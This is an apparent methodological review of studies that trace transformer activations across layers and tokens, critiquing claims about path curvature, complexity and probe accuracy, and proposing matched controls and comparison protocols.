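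The text also affected the angles. When Di Sipio and colleagues used all the words in the first paragraph of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the share of BERT-base angles outside the band rose from 4% to 12%. In ALBERT-large, which applies the same layer 24 times, the share of angles below 80° fell from 19% to 9%, and the share above 100° rose from 10% to 41%. The paragraph is longer than a single sentence and also includes words like "the" and "of", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of including those words.

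#### Bent paths and curved space

Beating this null model shows that the steps aren't independent random directions. A path can turn even in flat space, as it does when someone walks around a block, so this result doesn't support Di Sipio and colleagues' further claim that the space itself is curved. Evidence for curvature has to concern the space, such as triangles whose angles don't add up to 180°, as on the surface of a globe.

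The analogy to physics has the same gap. Light bending near the sun is evidence of curved spacetime because, in general relativity, no force pushes the light, so it takes the straightest path available. But a transformer layer pushes an activation by adding a vector to it, so the activation's path would bend even in flat space whenever two layers add vectors in different directions.

Di Sipio and colleagues define a metric (a rule for measuring distances) from the way attention compares words. They concede that it isn't strictly a metric, since it needn't be symmetric and can give negative values. The experiments don't use it, and all the lengths and angles come from the ordinary formulas for flat space. The researchers describe these measures as indirect evidence of curvature, but the results would look the same in a flat space with structured updates.

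#### Null models with more structure

The random steps also have no limit on how far they can end up from their starting point, but BERT's path does. BERT normalizes the activation after adding each half-layer's output, which keeps the activation's length roughly constant. The path therefore stays close to the surface of a sphere, and a chord can't be longer than the sphere's diameter.

Suppose every step is 0.6 times as long as the activation and goes in a random direction along the sphere. After 12 steps, the path length is 7.2 times the radius and the chord is typically 1.35 times the radius, so R is 5.3. The turning angles average 95°. These values are very close to BERT-base's, even though the directions have no learned structure. Di Sipio and colleagues don't report BERT's step lengths relative to its activations, and learned scaling makes the sphere only approximate, so we can't be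 sure that this explains the result. It would be easy to check with the recorded activations. The sphere's curvature would come from normalization and have nothing to do with "river" or "bank".

A trained network can also move all its tokens in roughly the same way. *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024) describes token paths through GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, as a tight bundle around a common average path. The paper also reports that an equation with a few fitted parameters and a random term approximates these paths well. So a token's path can differ enormously from random steps and still resemble the paths of almost all other tokens.

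A null model can preserve this common path by joining steps from different words into an artificial path, with the step at layer 1 taken from one word, the step at layer 2 from another, and so on. These artificial paths have the same average step at each layer as real paths, but their steps aren't coordinated across layers for any particular word. If real paths have the same angles and ratios as the artificial ones, their shape is a property of the layers, not of what the network does with each word.

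### Does bending measure complexity?

Pandey and colleagues make a more specific claim, that paths bend more when the model has more to compute. They ran 150 prompts through GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B and averaged the turning angles along each path. The prompts came in five groups of 30, with these average angles in GPT-2:

| Group | Example | Angle in radians |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical variations | "a small cat" | 0.31 |
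| Categories | "eagle" | 0.51 |
| Ambiguous words | "I walked along the river bank" | 0.58 |
| Analogies | "king is to queen as man is to" | 0.61 |
| Reasoning | One sentence ranking A above B, one ranking B above C, then "Therefore A compared to C is" | 0.78 |

Across the three models, the average was 0.71–0.83 radians (41–48°) for reasoning and 0.27–0.31 radians (15–18°) for lexical variations. In untrained networks, the differences between groups were below 0.05 radians. If the measurements are right, training makes these groups of prompts follow differently shaped paths.

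It's much less clear that complexity is the reason. The reasoning example has 16 words in three sentences, while the published lexical variations have one to four words and aren't sentences. The two groups therefore differ in length, punctuation and vocabulary as well as task.

The categories are a particular problem for the claim. They are single words such as "cat" and "eagle", which should be about as simple as lexical variations such as "a cat" or "a large gray cat", and "cat" is a published example in both groups. Yet in GPT-2, the trajectories for categories bent by 0.20 radians more than those for lexical variations, which is over 40% of the difference between lexical variations and reasoning. Something other than reasoning must cause a gap that large between two groups of simple nouns.

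Pandey and colleagues used four controls, none of which deals with length or wording:

- Shuffling the group labels shows that the groups differ by more than chance. They would also pass this test if they differed only in length.
- Giving the network random weights shows that the effect depends on training. A trained network can respond to length too.
- Shuffling the order of the layers destroys the pattern. This is expected whenever neighboring layers have similar activations, whatever the prompts.
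- Repeating the plots with several projection methods checks only the pictures.

Comparing prompts that differ by one edit would better test the claim that bending measures complexity. In the reasoning example, changing the last "C" to "B" gives "Therefore A compared to B is". The model can now look up the answer in the first sentence, whereas in the original it has to combine two sentences. Both versions have the same length and nearly the same words, so the original's trajectory should bend more if the claim is right. Swapping the letters in other prompts would rule out an effect of the letters themselves.

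Some of Di Sipio and colleagues' results are also evidence against a simple link between bending and complexity. In their plots of an ordinary paragraph in BERT, the sharpest bend was at the word "to".

#### Why the angles are so different

The angles from the two studies are hard to reconcile. In BERT-base, nearly all turning angles were between 80° and 100°. In GPT-2, the average was 18° for lexical variations and 45° for reasoning. Even the reasoning paths would count as remarkably straight by the thresholds of Di Sipio and colleagues. When Pandey and colleagues describe a path as more curved, its turning angles are closer to the 90° of random steps.

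Averaging over tokens could explain part of the gap. Pandey and colleagues usually track the prompt's average activation, while Di Sipio and colleagues track one word. Suppose successive steps of a single token have a cosine of 0.1 (an angle of 84°) because a small part of each step is the same for all tokens. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps the shared part and mostly cancels the rest, so the cosine rises to 0.64 and the angle falls to 50°.

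But averaging over four tokens would only reduce the angle to 72°, so this effect should make short prompts look more bent than long ones. Pandey and colleagues found the reverse. Averaging might explain the 45° angle for the reasoning prompts, but not the 18° angle for prompts with a few words.

The models also differ in how activation length changes across layers. BERT keeps it constant, which tends to push turning angles slightly above 90°. In GPT-2, the activations grow, so successive steps can share an outward direction. Massive activations could strengthen this effect. If a few huge coordinates keep growing over several layers, every step points mainly along them and the angles become small. These coordinates tend to be largest at the first token, which counts for more in the average of a short prompt, so they would make short prompts look straighter. But they wouldn't explain why single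 words bent more than short phrases.

It's also possible that the code measures something else, such as the angle between successive states. Pandey and colleagues report cosines of 0.70–0.85 between the activations of adjacent layers in the middle of GPT-2, which correspond to angles of 32–46°, about the size of the reported curvature. They have published their code, so anyone can check this and compute the angle for single tokens in GPT-2 and for averaged tokens in BERT. Until someone does, the absolute size of these angles isn't a good basis for any conclusion.

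#### Ambiguous words

Pandey and colleagues also compared a network's activations for ambiguous words in two contexts, such as "I walked along the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". The distance between the two activations grew by a factor of 4.9 to 5.6 from the first layer to the last, depending on the model. For unambiguous words, it grew by a factor of only 1.1. They conclude that the network gradually resolves the word to one meaning, starting about a fifth of the way through its layers.

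We would expect the distance to grow as context reaches the word. But the two sentences share little except "I", "the" and "bank", so this isn't a one-edit comparison, and the distance includes the effects of walking and depositing money as well as the meaning of "bank". The control is more surprising than the main result. Attention also brings context into unambiguous words, so their activations should separate somewhat in different sentences. The factor of 1.1 may mean that the control sentences were more alike than the sentences with ambiguous words.

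Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The figure caption for this experiment gives a ratio of 6.5 "in mock data", while the text gives 5.6 for GPT-2. It is unclear whether the phrase is left over from a draft or the figure doesn't show real measurements. The text places the start of the separation in GPT-2 both around layer 5 and at about 22% of the depth, which is between layers 2 and 3 of 12. The angles for analogies are 0.54–0.61 radians in the main text and 0.58–0.65 in the appendix. Someone should rerun the experiment from the published code before relying on these numbers.

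Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that all their findings are correlations. Even with perfect controls, a path could bend more on hard prompts without the bending having any effect. An average angle also discards most of the information about the path. Damirchi and colleagues, who try to predict correct answers from paths, keep the individual steps.

### How correcting for length changes a result

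Research on generated text shows how much length can matter. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) followed the newest token's activation at a fixed layer while models solved 1,500 problems in competitive programming, mathematics and logic. These paths run horizontally, from token to token, so they can have thousands of steps, and the number depends on the problem.

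The main measure was directness, the straight-line distance between a path's endpoints divided by the path's length. A random path of N equal steps has a directness of about 1/√N, so directness falls from about 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.05 after 400. Models write more on hard problems, so their paths would look less direct on those problems even if every step were random.

Gjølbye and colleagues estimated each problem's difficulty from how often 32 models solved it. They compared six models trained to reason step by step against ordinary versions of the same or similar models. For the reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between directness and difficulty was −0.73, which suggests that these models take less direct paths on harder problems.

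They then removed the effect of length. For each model and layer, they fitted a straight line predicting directness from the logarithm of the number of generated tokens, and kept only the differences from that line. These differences had a correlation of +0.41 with difficulty, so paths on harder problems tended to be more direct than expected for their length. For the ordinary models, the corrected correlation was −0.04.

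The corrected difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones was smaller on mathematics problems, where the medians were +0.05 and −0.11, and on logic problems, where they were +0.26 and +0.24. So even after the correction, reasoning training does not consistently make hard problems produce more direct paths.

The size of the effect also depends on how we correct for length. For example, purely random paths of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps have a directness of 0.1, 0.032 and 0.01. If we fit a straight line to these values against the logarithm of length, they differ from the line by +0.008, −0.016 and +0.008. The longest path now seems more direct than expected, although all three are random. If the hardest problems produce the longest paths, this error alone could create a positive correlation. Gjølbye and colleagues checked for remaining effects of length with a rank correlation, which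 can miss a U-shaped pattern like this one.

They also tried other corrections. Predicting directness from 1/√N, which fits a random path exactly, ranked the models in nearly the same order as the main correction (an agreement of 0.96), so the poor fit of the straight line is unlikely to explain everything. But agreement fell to −0.003 when they took the logarithm of directness as well, and to −0.62 when they compared only problems with similar lengths. They report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models on programming problems appeared with all four methods, though its size varied.

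The other main measure, how much the local bending varies along the path, was more consistent across the corrections, but its median correlation with difficulty for the reasoning models on programming problems still ranged from −0.50 to −0.02, depending on the method. The reversal is good evidence that the uncorrected result was misleading, but weaker evidence for the corrected result.

Prompt length affects paths through the layers differently. Every prompt passes through the same number of layers in a given model, so correcting for the number of steps would not help with Pandey and colleagues' prompts. Length can still affect their result because they average over tokens and because it changes what each token can attend to. The best remedy in their case is to use prompts of equal length.

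### Controls for a claim about path shape

| Control | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| Replace a word with one of the same number of tokens, and track a later word that doesn't change | Shifted positions, and differences between the edited words themselves |
| Make a second replacement that keeps the meaning | The effect of changing any word at all |
| Match prompts for length, punctuation and vocabulary, and vary only the task | Length and wording as the cause of a difference between groups |
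| Compare with random steps of the same lengths | High dimension, depth and unequal step lengths |
| Compare with random steps that also keep the activation's length at each layer | Normalization in models like BERT, and growth in models like GPT-2 |
| Join steps from different words into artificial paths | The average path that all words share |
| Run the same prompts through an untrained network | Effects of the architecture alone |
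| Standardize the coordinates, or leave out the largest ones | Shapes that come from massive activations |
| For generated text, compare outputs of equal length and try several corrections | The number of steps, and errors in any one correction |
| Change the bend directly, and compare with changes of equal size that leave it alone | A bend that accompanies the behavior without affecting it |

The comparisons with random steps, the artificial paths and the standardized coordinates need only activations the experimenter has already recorded. The untrained network requires one more run per prompt. Writing the matched prompts takes the most work, and better statistics can't replace it. If every reasoning prompt is long and every simple prompt is short, no analysis of their paths can separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of length.

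## Testing whether trajectories add to probes and activation analysis

Trajectories that differ reliably between two groups of prompts may still be of no use if a classifier can distinguish the groups using activations from a single layer. Their value also depends on what we want to know. They might help us predict something about a given input, such as whether the model's answer to it is right, show how the network behaves on untried inputs, or show whether the network uses a state that a classifier can read. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

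### A path holds no more than the input

A trained network is normally deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activations. (An injected random vector counts as part of the input.) The input therefore determines the whole path and every length, angle and ratio we could compute from it. In Shannon's sense, where information is a reduction in uncertainty, these numbers can't contain more information about anything than the full input does.

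The same is true of a complete layer. The activations of all tokens at layer 5 determine everything that happens later in the forward pass, so the path after layer 5 adds no information. Two runs with the same activations at layer 5 continue identically even if their earlier paths differed, so a bend in the path can affect the output only through the states it leads to.

Classifiers rarely read a complete layer, though. Many read only the last token, and that token's activation at layer 5 doesn't determine its activation at layer 20, because attention adds information from other tokens in between. The last token's path can therefore contain Shannon information that its activation at one layer lacks. But this gain comes from reading more of the network, so a classifier that reads several layers without treating them as a path would get it too.

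Layers can't create information about the input, but they can make it easier to use. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, no linear classifier can tell from them whether exactly one is 1. But suppose a layer computes m = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The answer is then x₁ + x₂ − 2m, so a linear classifier given x₁, x₂ and m can get it right every time.

Layer-to-layer displacements don't even have this advantage over the activations themselves. Suppose a linear classifier reads three activations through their displacements, with weights 3 and 2:

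3[h(1) − h(0)] + 2[h(2) − h(1)] = −3h(0) + h(1) + 2h(2).

The right-hand side is a linear classifier on the three concatenated activations. In general, if w(l) is the weight vector for the displacement from layer l to layer l+1, then h(l) gets the weight w(l−1) − w(l), with the missing terms at the two ends set to zero. So a linear classifier on concatenated activations can reproduce any linear classifier on displacements. The reverse isn't true, because adding the same vector to every activation on the path leaves all the displacements unchanged.

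If classifiers trained on displacements nevertheless do better, they must generalize better from limited data. This can happen because displacements leave out some of the information in the activations. Suppose each answer has two activations, t and t + c, where t depends on the topic and c is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. In the training data, right answers happen to have t = 5 and wrong ones t = −5. A classifier trained on the activations will probably learn the topic, since that separates the answers by a wide margin. It will then get every answer wrong on a new benchmark where right answers have t = −5 and wrong ones t = 5, while a classifier trained on the displacement, c, will get them all right.

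Training data with varied topics would help the first classifier, but more data of the same kind wouldn't. If the answer had depended on t instead of c, the displacement would have been useless. Using displacements therefore means assuming that the parts of the activation that stay the same between layers are mostly misleading.

### Behavior that the data never reveals

Choosing the input can tell us something about the network that no analysis of recorded data could. Consider the functions

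f(x) = x and g(x) = x + max(0, x − 1).

The networks f and g agree for every x up to 1. If the whole dataset lies in that range, the extra unit in g always outputs zero, and neither a probing classifier nor a plot of the trajectories can distinguish the two networks by their behavior. They differ at x = 2, where f gives 2 and g gives 3.

The choice of input matters a great deal, since an experimenter who tries 0.5 or −3 learns nothing. The output at x = 2 was enough to reveal the difference, and recording the internal units only shows where the extra 1 came from. Finding the privileged directions described earlier also depended on the choice of input, because ordinary text doesn't supply rotations of a controlled size in a chosen direction.

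We could read the extra term from the weights of a network this small, but that is rarely practical in a language model. As with the hidden pathways described earlier, finding the extra unit shows what the network could do, but not what it normally does.

### Readable, necessary and still not portable

Since a probing classifier can read information that the network never uses, we need an intervention to find out whether a state matters. Even a successful intervention may support less than it seems to. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguishes four kinds of evidence about an attention head:

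- Removing the head damages a behavior.
- A classifier can read the task from the head's output.
- Restoring the head's original output repairs the damage in the same prompt.
- Moving that output into a different prompt makes the model perform the original task there.

Quirke tested heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. Removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B made the right answers to clock-time questions about 6.5 times less likely, while right answers on the next most affected task became only 1.6 times less likely. Restoring the most important of these heads at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when it was restored at the answer's tokens. This head therefore seems to specify which operation the model should perform.

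Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt, which made the addition prompt's answer 3.4 times as likely. But in the control, where the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target, the source's answer became 3.8 times as likely. The head therefore carried something about the prompt in general, not "addition". It is in the first layer, where its only input is the tokens' embeddings, so it may not be the most likely place to find a reusable instruction to perform addition.

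Of the 15 possible combinations of model and task, roughly 8 received the full test, and Quirke found no clean transfer in any of them. The method did work in an easier case, where it could transfer vectors already known to carry a task into prompts that left the task open. Overriding an explicit request is harder, and in small networks trained for the purpose, Quirke found a state that could do this in only one of three training runs. The negative results therefore don't show that language models lack such states.

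#### What recording every layer adds to patching

Patching an activation and measuring the output is enough to show that the activation matters. Recording the other layers is most useful when the output doesn't change. Suppose the output is the difference between two later units, and a patch raises each of them by 2. The output stays the same, as it would if no later unit used the patched activation, but a recording shows that both units responded.

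The recording doesn't prove that either unit matters for the output, because both changes are only effects of the patch. To test whether a unit matters, the experimenter has to repeat the patch while holding that unit at its baseline value, which changes the output by 2. Recording every layer takes only one patched run, so it's an efficient way to find the next intervention, but it can't replace that intervention. For a head like Quirke's, the recording could show at which layer the effects of an addition patch and a subtraction patch stop differing.

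Damirchi and colleagues propose patching individual components and measuring how their classifier's score changes, but they haven't tried this. The method would identify the components that affect the score, which may not be the ones that affect the model's answer.

### Tools for a fair comparison

A classifier with many parameters can do well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so a classifier could learn the labels only by memorizing them. If a classifier scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, most of its success may be due to its own capacity to memorize.

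A control matters for trajectories because the classifiers differ so much in size. Damirchi and colleagues use an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step, with 4.8 million parameters, whereas a linear classifier on one activation of Llama 3.1 8B has about 4,100. A suitable control would give each possible last word of an answer a random label and train both classifiers to predict the labels.

Usable information is a way to define "easier to use" exactly. For a chosen family of classifiers, such as all linear ones, it is the lowest prediction error the family can reach without the input minus the lowest error it can reach with the input, both measured in bits. In the example with x₁ and x₂, the inputs contain 1 bit of Shannon information about the answer, but a linear classifier can use none of it. Once the layer has computed m, a linear classifier can use the full bit.

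Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, asks how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline:

(error with the baseline alone) − (error with the baseline and the new representation).

Suppose a classifier on layer 14 has an error of 0.50 bits, and adding the rest of the path lowers it to 0.47, so the path adds 0.03 bits. If we had only trained a separate classifier on the path and found an error of 0.48 bits, we couldn't have told whether the path held new information or the same information in a form that was easier to use.

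How much the displacements add depends on the baseline. They may add a good deal to a baseline that uses only layer 14. If the baseline uses all layers and the classifiers are linear, the displacements add nothing, as the equation above shows, so any difference in an experiment must come from how the classifiers learn.

Networks with random weights can also serve as a baseline. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well they could reconstruct a layer's input from its output in nine trained image-recognition networks. Layers that hardly compressed their input scored close to 1 at any depth, so a high score could reflect a layer's shape rather than its training. They subtracted the score of a layer of the same shape with random weights to isolate the effect of training.

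The difference was more robust than the score. Scores for layers with a real bottleneck kept rising as the reconstruction model got larger, but switching from the smallest model to the largest changed the sign of the difference in only 2 of 20 cases. Spiridonov and colleagues also gave random layers one property of the trained weights at a time. Copying the trained singular vectors raised the score in 11 of 13 networks, while copying the sizes of the singular values tended to lower it. A trajectory study could use the same approach to find which learned property a classifier depends on.

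### Do trajectories predict correct answers better?

The most direct evidence comes from three papers that train classifiers to judge a language model's answers. Besides Damirchi and colleagues' paper, these are *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*, from the same institute, and a study of the model's confidence by Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*. None of them reports a comparison with an untrained network or with random labels. They also differ in how closely the static baseline matches the path classifier:

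| Study | What the path classifier reads | What the static baseline reads | Tuning of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damirchi and colleagues | Displacements at every token and layer | The answer's last token at the middle layer | Training settings tuned, layer fixed |
| *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* | The same displacements, plus activations at six layers | The last token at one layer | Layer chosen on validation data |
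| Eusebi and colleagues | Ten distinct measures of the path per layer, at the prompt's last token, plus the output probability | Activations at every layer, apparently at the same token | Not described |

#### Displacements against one layer

Damirchi and colleagues trained each classifier on one multiple-choice benchmark and tested it on eight others. With Llama 3.1 8B and training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the path classifier averaged 79.3% on the other benchmarks and the linear classifier 70.5%. They repeated this with eight training benchmarks. The path classifier scored higher on unseen benchmarks every time, by 0.8 to 11.7 points (5.7 on average). On the benchmark it had trained on, its average lead was only 2.1 points, and it scored lower than the linear classifier on three of the eight. This is roughly what we'd expect if displacements mainly help with generalization.

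The path classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, which is suspicious because the one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1%. Without BoolQ, the lead from training on ARC-Challenge falls from 8.8 points to 4.2.

The middle layer wasn't a particularly unfair choice. Using the best of the last 16 layers would have raised the linear classifier's average over all benchmarks by about 1 to 2 points for the three training sets tested, which is much less than the path classifier's lead. The difference in what the classifiers read is a bigger problem. Damirchi and colleagues' variations on their method show how much it matters. These are the average accuracies on unseen benchmarks for three training sets:

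| Classifier | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one activation | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM on raw activations | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| LSTM on displacements | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Displacements without their order | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| LSTM on displacements, last token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |
| LSTM on displacements, middle layer only | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |

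Most of the improvement did not come from taking differences between layers. An LSTM that read raw activations did better than one that read displacements when both were trained on ARC-Challenge, about as well when they were trained on ARC-Easy, and worse when they were trained on OpenBookQA. On average, the raw-activation LSTM scored 76.7% and the displacement LSTM 77.5%. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the OpenBookQA result to the supporting facts in its prompts, which may encourage a classifier on raw activations to learn the wording.

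The results for detecting toxic text were similar. Both LSTMs beat the linear classifier on an unseen dataset in all four models, by 2 to 19 points, but the difference between displacements and raw activations ranged only from −1.2 to +2.2 points.

The last-token row is better evidence that reading across layers helps, because it uses the same token as the linear classifier and improves on it by 3.2 and 5.1 points. However, it also uses an LSTM instead of a linear classifier. The comparison lacks a linear classifier on the last token at all layers, which would have shown how much the extra layers contribute.

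Order seems to matter too, since discarding it lowered performance by 3.6 to 6.1 points. But the classifier without order also lacked information about which layer and token each displacement came from, and a displacement at layer 3 may mean something different from the same displacement at layer 30. Labeling each displacement with its layer and token would separate the effect of this information from the effect of processing the path in sequence.

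Damirchi and colleagues tested four simple measures of a path's shape: step length, change in step length, curvature and path length. They chose rules with knowledge of the right answers, but no single measure consistently matched the model's own accuracy. This makes it less likely that a path's overall bending indicates much about whether an answer is right.

#### A second test, and the missing starting point

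*Reasoning Errors* repeats the comparison with a better-tuned baseline, choosing the linear classifier's layer on validation data. It counts an item as correct only if the right answer scores higher than every other option. On Llama, the displacement classifier scored an average of 5.7 points higher than the linear classifier on unseen benchmarks across six training sets. It was ahead for five of them and 0.9 points behind for the sixth, ARC-Challenge.

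The advantage didn't carry over to the other two models. Across three training sets and all eight reasoning benchmarks, the displacement classifier averaged 68.6% on Qwen2.5-14B, and the linear classifier averaged 68.8%. On Qwen3-30B, they averaged 71.6% and 74.1%. Damirchi and colleagues had reported leads of 9 to 17 points on unseen benchmarks for Qwen2.5-14B.

The two papers may measure accuracy differently. A linear classifier trained on ARC-Challenge and tested on Story Cloze, where the task is to pick the better of two endings, scored 66.0% in Damirchi and colleagues' paper and 91.3% in the later one. Damirchi and colleagues don't define accuracy. If they judged each ending separately, a classifier could rank the endings correctly and still score badly because its cutoff between right and wrong didn't suit the new benchmark. Part of the path classifier's lead could then come from a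 cutoff that transfers better.

*Reasoning Errors* argues that displacements leave out where the path starts. The starting point matters if, for example, a later layer responds only to values above 3, because a move from 5 to 6 can then change that layer's output, while a move from 0 to 1 can't. Adding the starting activation would restore everything, including the misleading features that the subtraction was meant to remove. The paper's detector therefore adds only part of the state. One component assigns the last token's state to one of 128 learned regions. Another uses the directions of the activations at six layers, without their lengths.

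The full detector beat the one using only displacements by 7 to 12 points on unseen benchmarks, and the linear classifier by 10 to 21 points. It was also the best of the three trained detectors on average for both Qwen models. This is good evidence that displacements alone leave out useful information.

It is weaker evidence that displacements are needed at all. The main comparison adds components to the displacement classifier and never removes the displacements. The closest thing to the missing test is a variant with a separate score for each component, trained on ARC-Challenge:

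| Benchmark | Displacements | Directions at six layers | All components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.4 | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Story Cloze | 81.6 | 94.8 | 96.1 |
| FACTOR-expert | 40.3 | 69.5 | 57.2 |
| VitaminC | 60.3 | 53.1 | 65.0 |

On the two reasoning benchmarks, the directions alone came within 2 points of the full combination. The direction component has about 38,000 parameters, while the displacement component has 4.7 million. On FACTOR-expert, which tests for small factual errors, combining the components made the result much worse. Displacements did better than directions only on VitaminC, which compares claims with evidence. These results come from one training run in which all components learned together, so a separately trained classifier on directions might do better or worse.

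The detector also didn't need the state at every layer. It averaged 75.6% on the reasoning benchmarks when its two state components read six layers from the middle third of the network, and 74.0% when they read all 32.

*Reasoning Errors* also tests whether its detector relies on the wording of the answer. A regression predicted almost nothing about the wording from the displacement component's output (R² = 0.007), but somewhat more from the last token's raw activation (0.086). This comparison is not quite fair to the linear classifier, which reduces the raw activation to a single score. The raw activation has 4,096 numbers and was not trained to discard anything. A better test would measure how well each method's final score predicts the wording.

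*Reasoning Errors* includes checks that use no activations, and these are worth copying. Choosing the shortest answer is right 95.9% of the time on HaluEval, a benchmark of made-up answers, so the paper leaves that benchmark out. The model's own probabilities beat the full detector by 5 to 14 points on all three FACTOR benchmarks, which test for small factual errors, but were 18 points behind it on reasoning.

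#### Path measures against every layer

Eusebi and colleagues make the closest comparison, because their static baseline also uses every layer. They tested nine models on five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions and tried to predict which answers were wrong. They build each trajectory by adding up only the outputs of the feed-forward networks, layer by layer. At each layer they measure, for example, the size of the update, its angle with the previous update, and whether it points toward the trajectory's final state. They list eleven measures, two of which are numerically identical.

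They judge a method by how well it ranks the wrong answers last. They rank the answers by confidence, compute the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average these rates. If one of four answers is wrong, the average is 0.06 when it is ranked last and 0.52 when it is ranked first. The scores below are these averages multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

The path measures and the model's probability for its chosen answer together beat that probability alone in 41 of 45 model-dataset pairs. The largest improvement was from 50.5 to 28.7. But the path classifier was trained on labeled errors from the same dataset, while using the probability alone required no training. A classifier trained on the probabilities of all four options would have been a fairer baseline.

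The path measures did less well against the classifier that reads the activations at every layer. Eusebi and colleagues count 24 combinations in which their method matches or beats it, but their published scores show only 10, one of them a tie. Reaching 24 requires counting a deficit of up to 1 point as a match, which is generous on a dataset like CosmosQA, where several scores are between 1 and 4. Without the output probability, the path measures beat the activations in 2 of 45 combinations.

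The path measures improved on the plain probability most in HaluSum, a set of questions about summaries. Even there, the classifier on all activations outperformed the path measures by 3 to 14 points for all nine models. The activations therefore contained more usable information about errors in that set than the path measures did, even though Eusebi and colleagues describe no tuning of the classifier.

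With ten numbers per layer, the path measures often performed nearly as well as methods that use thousands, and each number has a geometric meaning that someone can inspect. On HaluSum, for instance, wrong answers from one Qwen model tended to involve unusually large updates near the end, but the patterns differed between datasets. In preliminary tests on datasets left out of training, the method outperformed the output probability in only some cases.

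#### Paths across tokens

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, follow a path across tokens rather than layers. They apply a probing classifier after each token of a model's written reasoning, then train a second classifier on how the probe's output rises and falls. They tested detection of harmful responses on 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In 34 of these, the static score was below 70 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), and the second classifier raised it by 21.7 points on average.

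Gains are almost certain to look largest where the baseline is weakest. If the second classifier scored 85 everywhere, its gain would be 55 over a baseline of 30 and 5 over a baseline of 80. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also report strong results on the Aegis dataset, but they trained only the second classifier on Aegis, not the static one. When they trained both only on another dataset, WildGuardMix, the second classifier still improved results for six of seven models, by 1 to 50 points. For predicting mathematical errors, training on one dataset and testing on the other brought no gain for the five Llama and Qwen models. These comparisons do not test whether the path across layers helps.

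### A protocol for matched comparisons

All classifiers in a comparison should use the same items, tokens and data splits, with the same number of tuning runs. The experimenter should choose settings on validation data, test on unseen benchmarks and repeat the training with several random seeds. The following comparisons would then separate the possible sources of an advantage:

1. **Against the text and the output.** Train classifiers on the length and words of the answer and on the model's own output probabilities. If the path classifier can't beat these, it has no practical value for prediction, however well it does against a single layer.
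2. **One layer against all layers.** Compare the best single layer with the activations of all layers joined together, using the same type of classifier. A gain supports reading more layers but says nothing yet about motion.
3. **Activations against displacements.** Keep the layers, tokens and classifier fixed, and change only whether the classifier gets activations or displacements. A consistent lead for displacements on unseen benchmarks would count in favor of following the motion. A tie or a loss would count against it. Adding the first activation to the displacements then shows whether leaving out the starting point helped or hurt.
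4. **More data, and more varied data.** If displacements only help a classifier learn faster, their lead should shrink as the training set grows. If they protect it from misleading features of one benchmark, the lead should shrink when the training set covers many benchmarks.
5. **Shuffled layers.** Put the layers in a random order, the same for every example, and retrain. A linear classifier on joined layers should do equally well, which provides a check on the code. If a sequence classifier also does equally well, the order of the path isn't the source of its success.
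6. **Untrained networks and random labels.** Run the full comparison on a network with random weights, and again with labels that only memorization could predict. An advantage that survives either change doesn't come from what the language model learned about the task.
7. **Injected inputs against ordinary data.** Build pairs of networks that differ only outside the range of the dataset, as f and g do. Give one team recordings from ordinary inputs and another team the same number of injected runs. Choosing the input adds value if the second team finds the differences more often, without too many false alarms.
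8. **Every layer against the output.** Keep the injected runs fixed, and let one team see only the outputs while another sees all the layers. Ask both which component causes the difference, then disable that component to check. Recording the path adds value if the team with all the layers is right more often or needs fewer further interventions.
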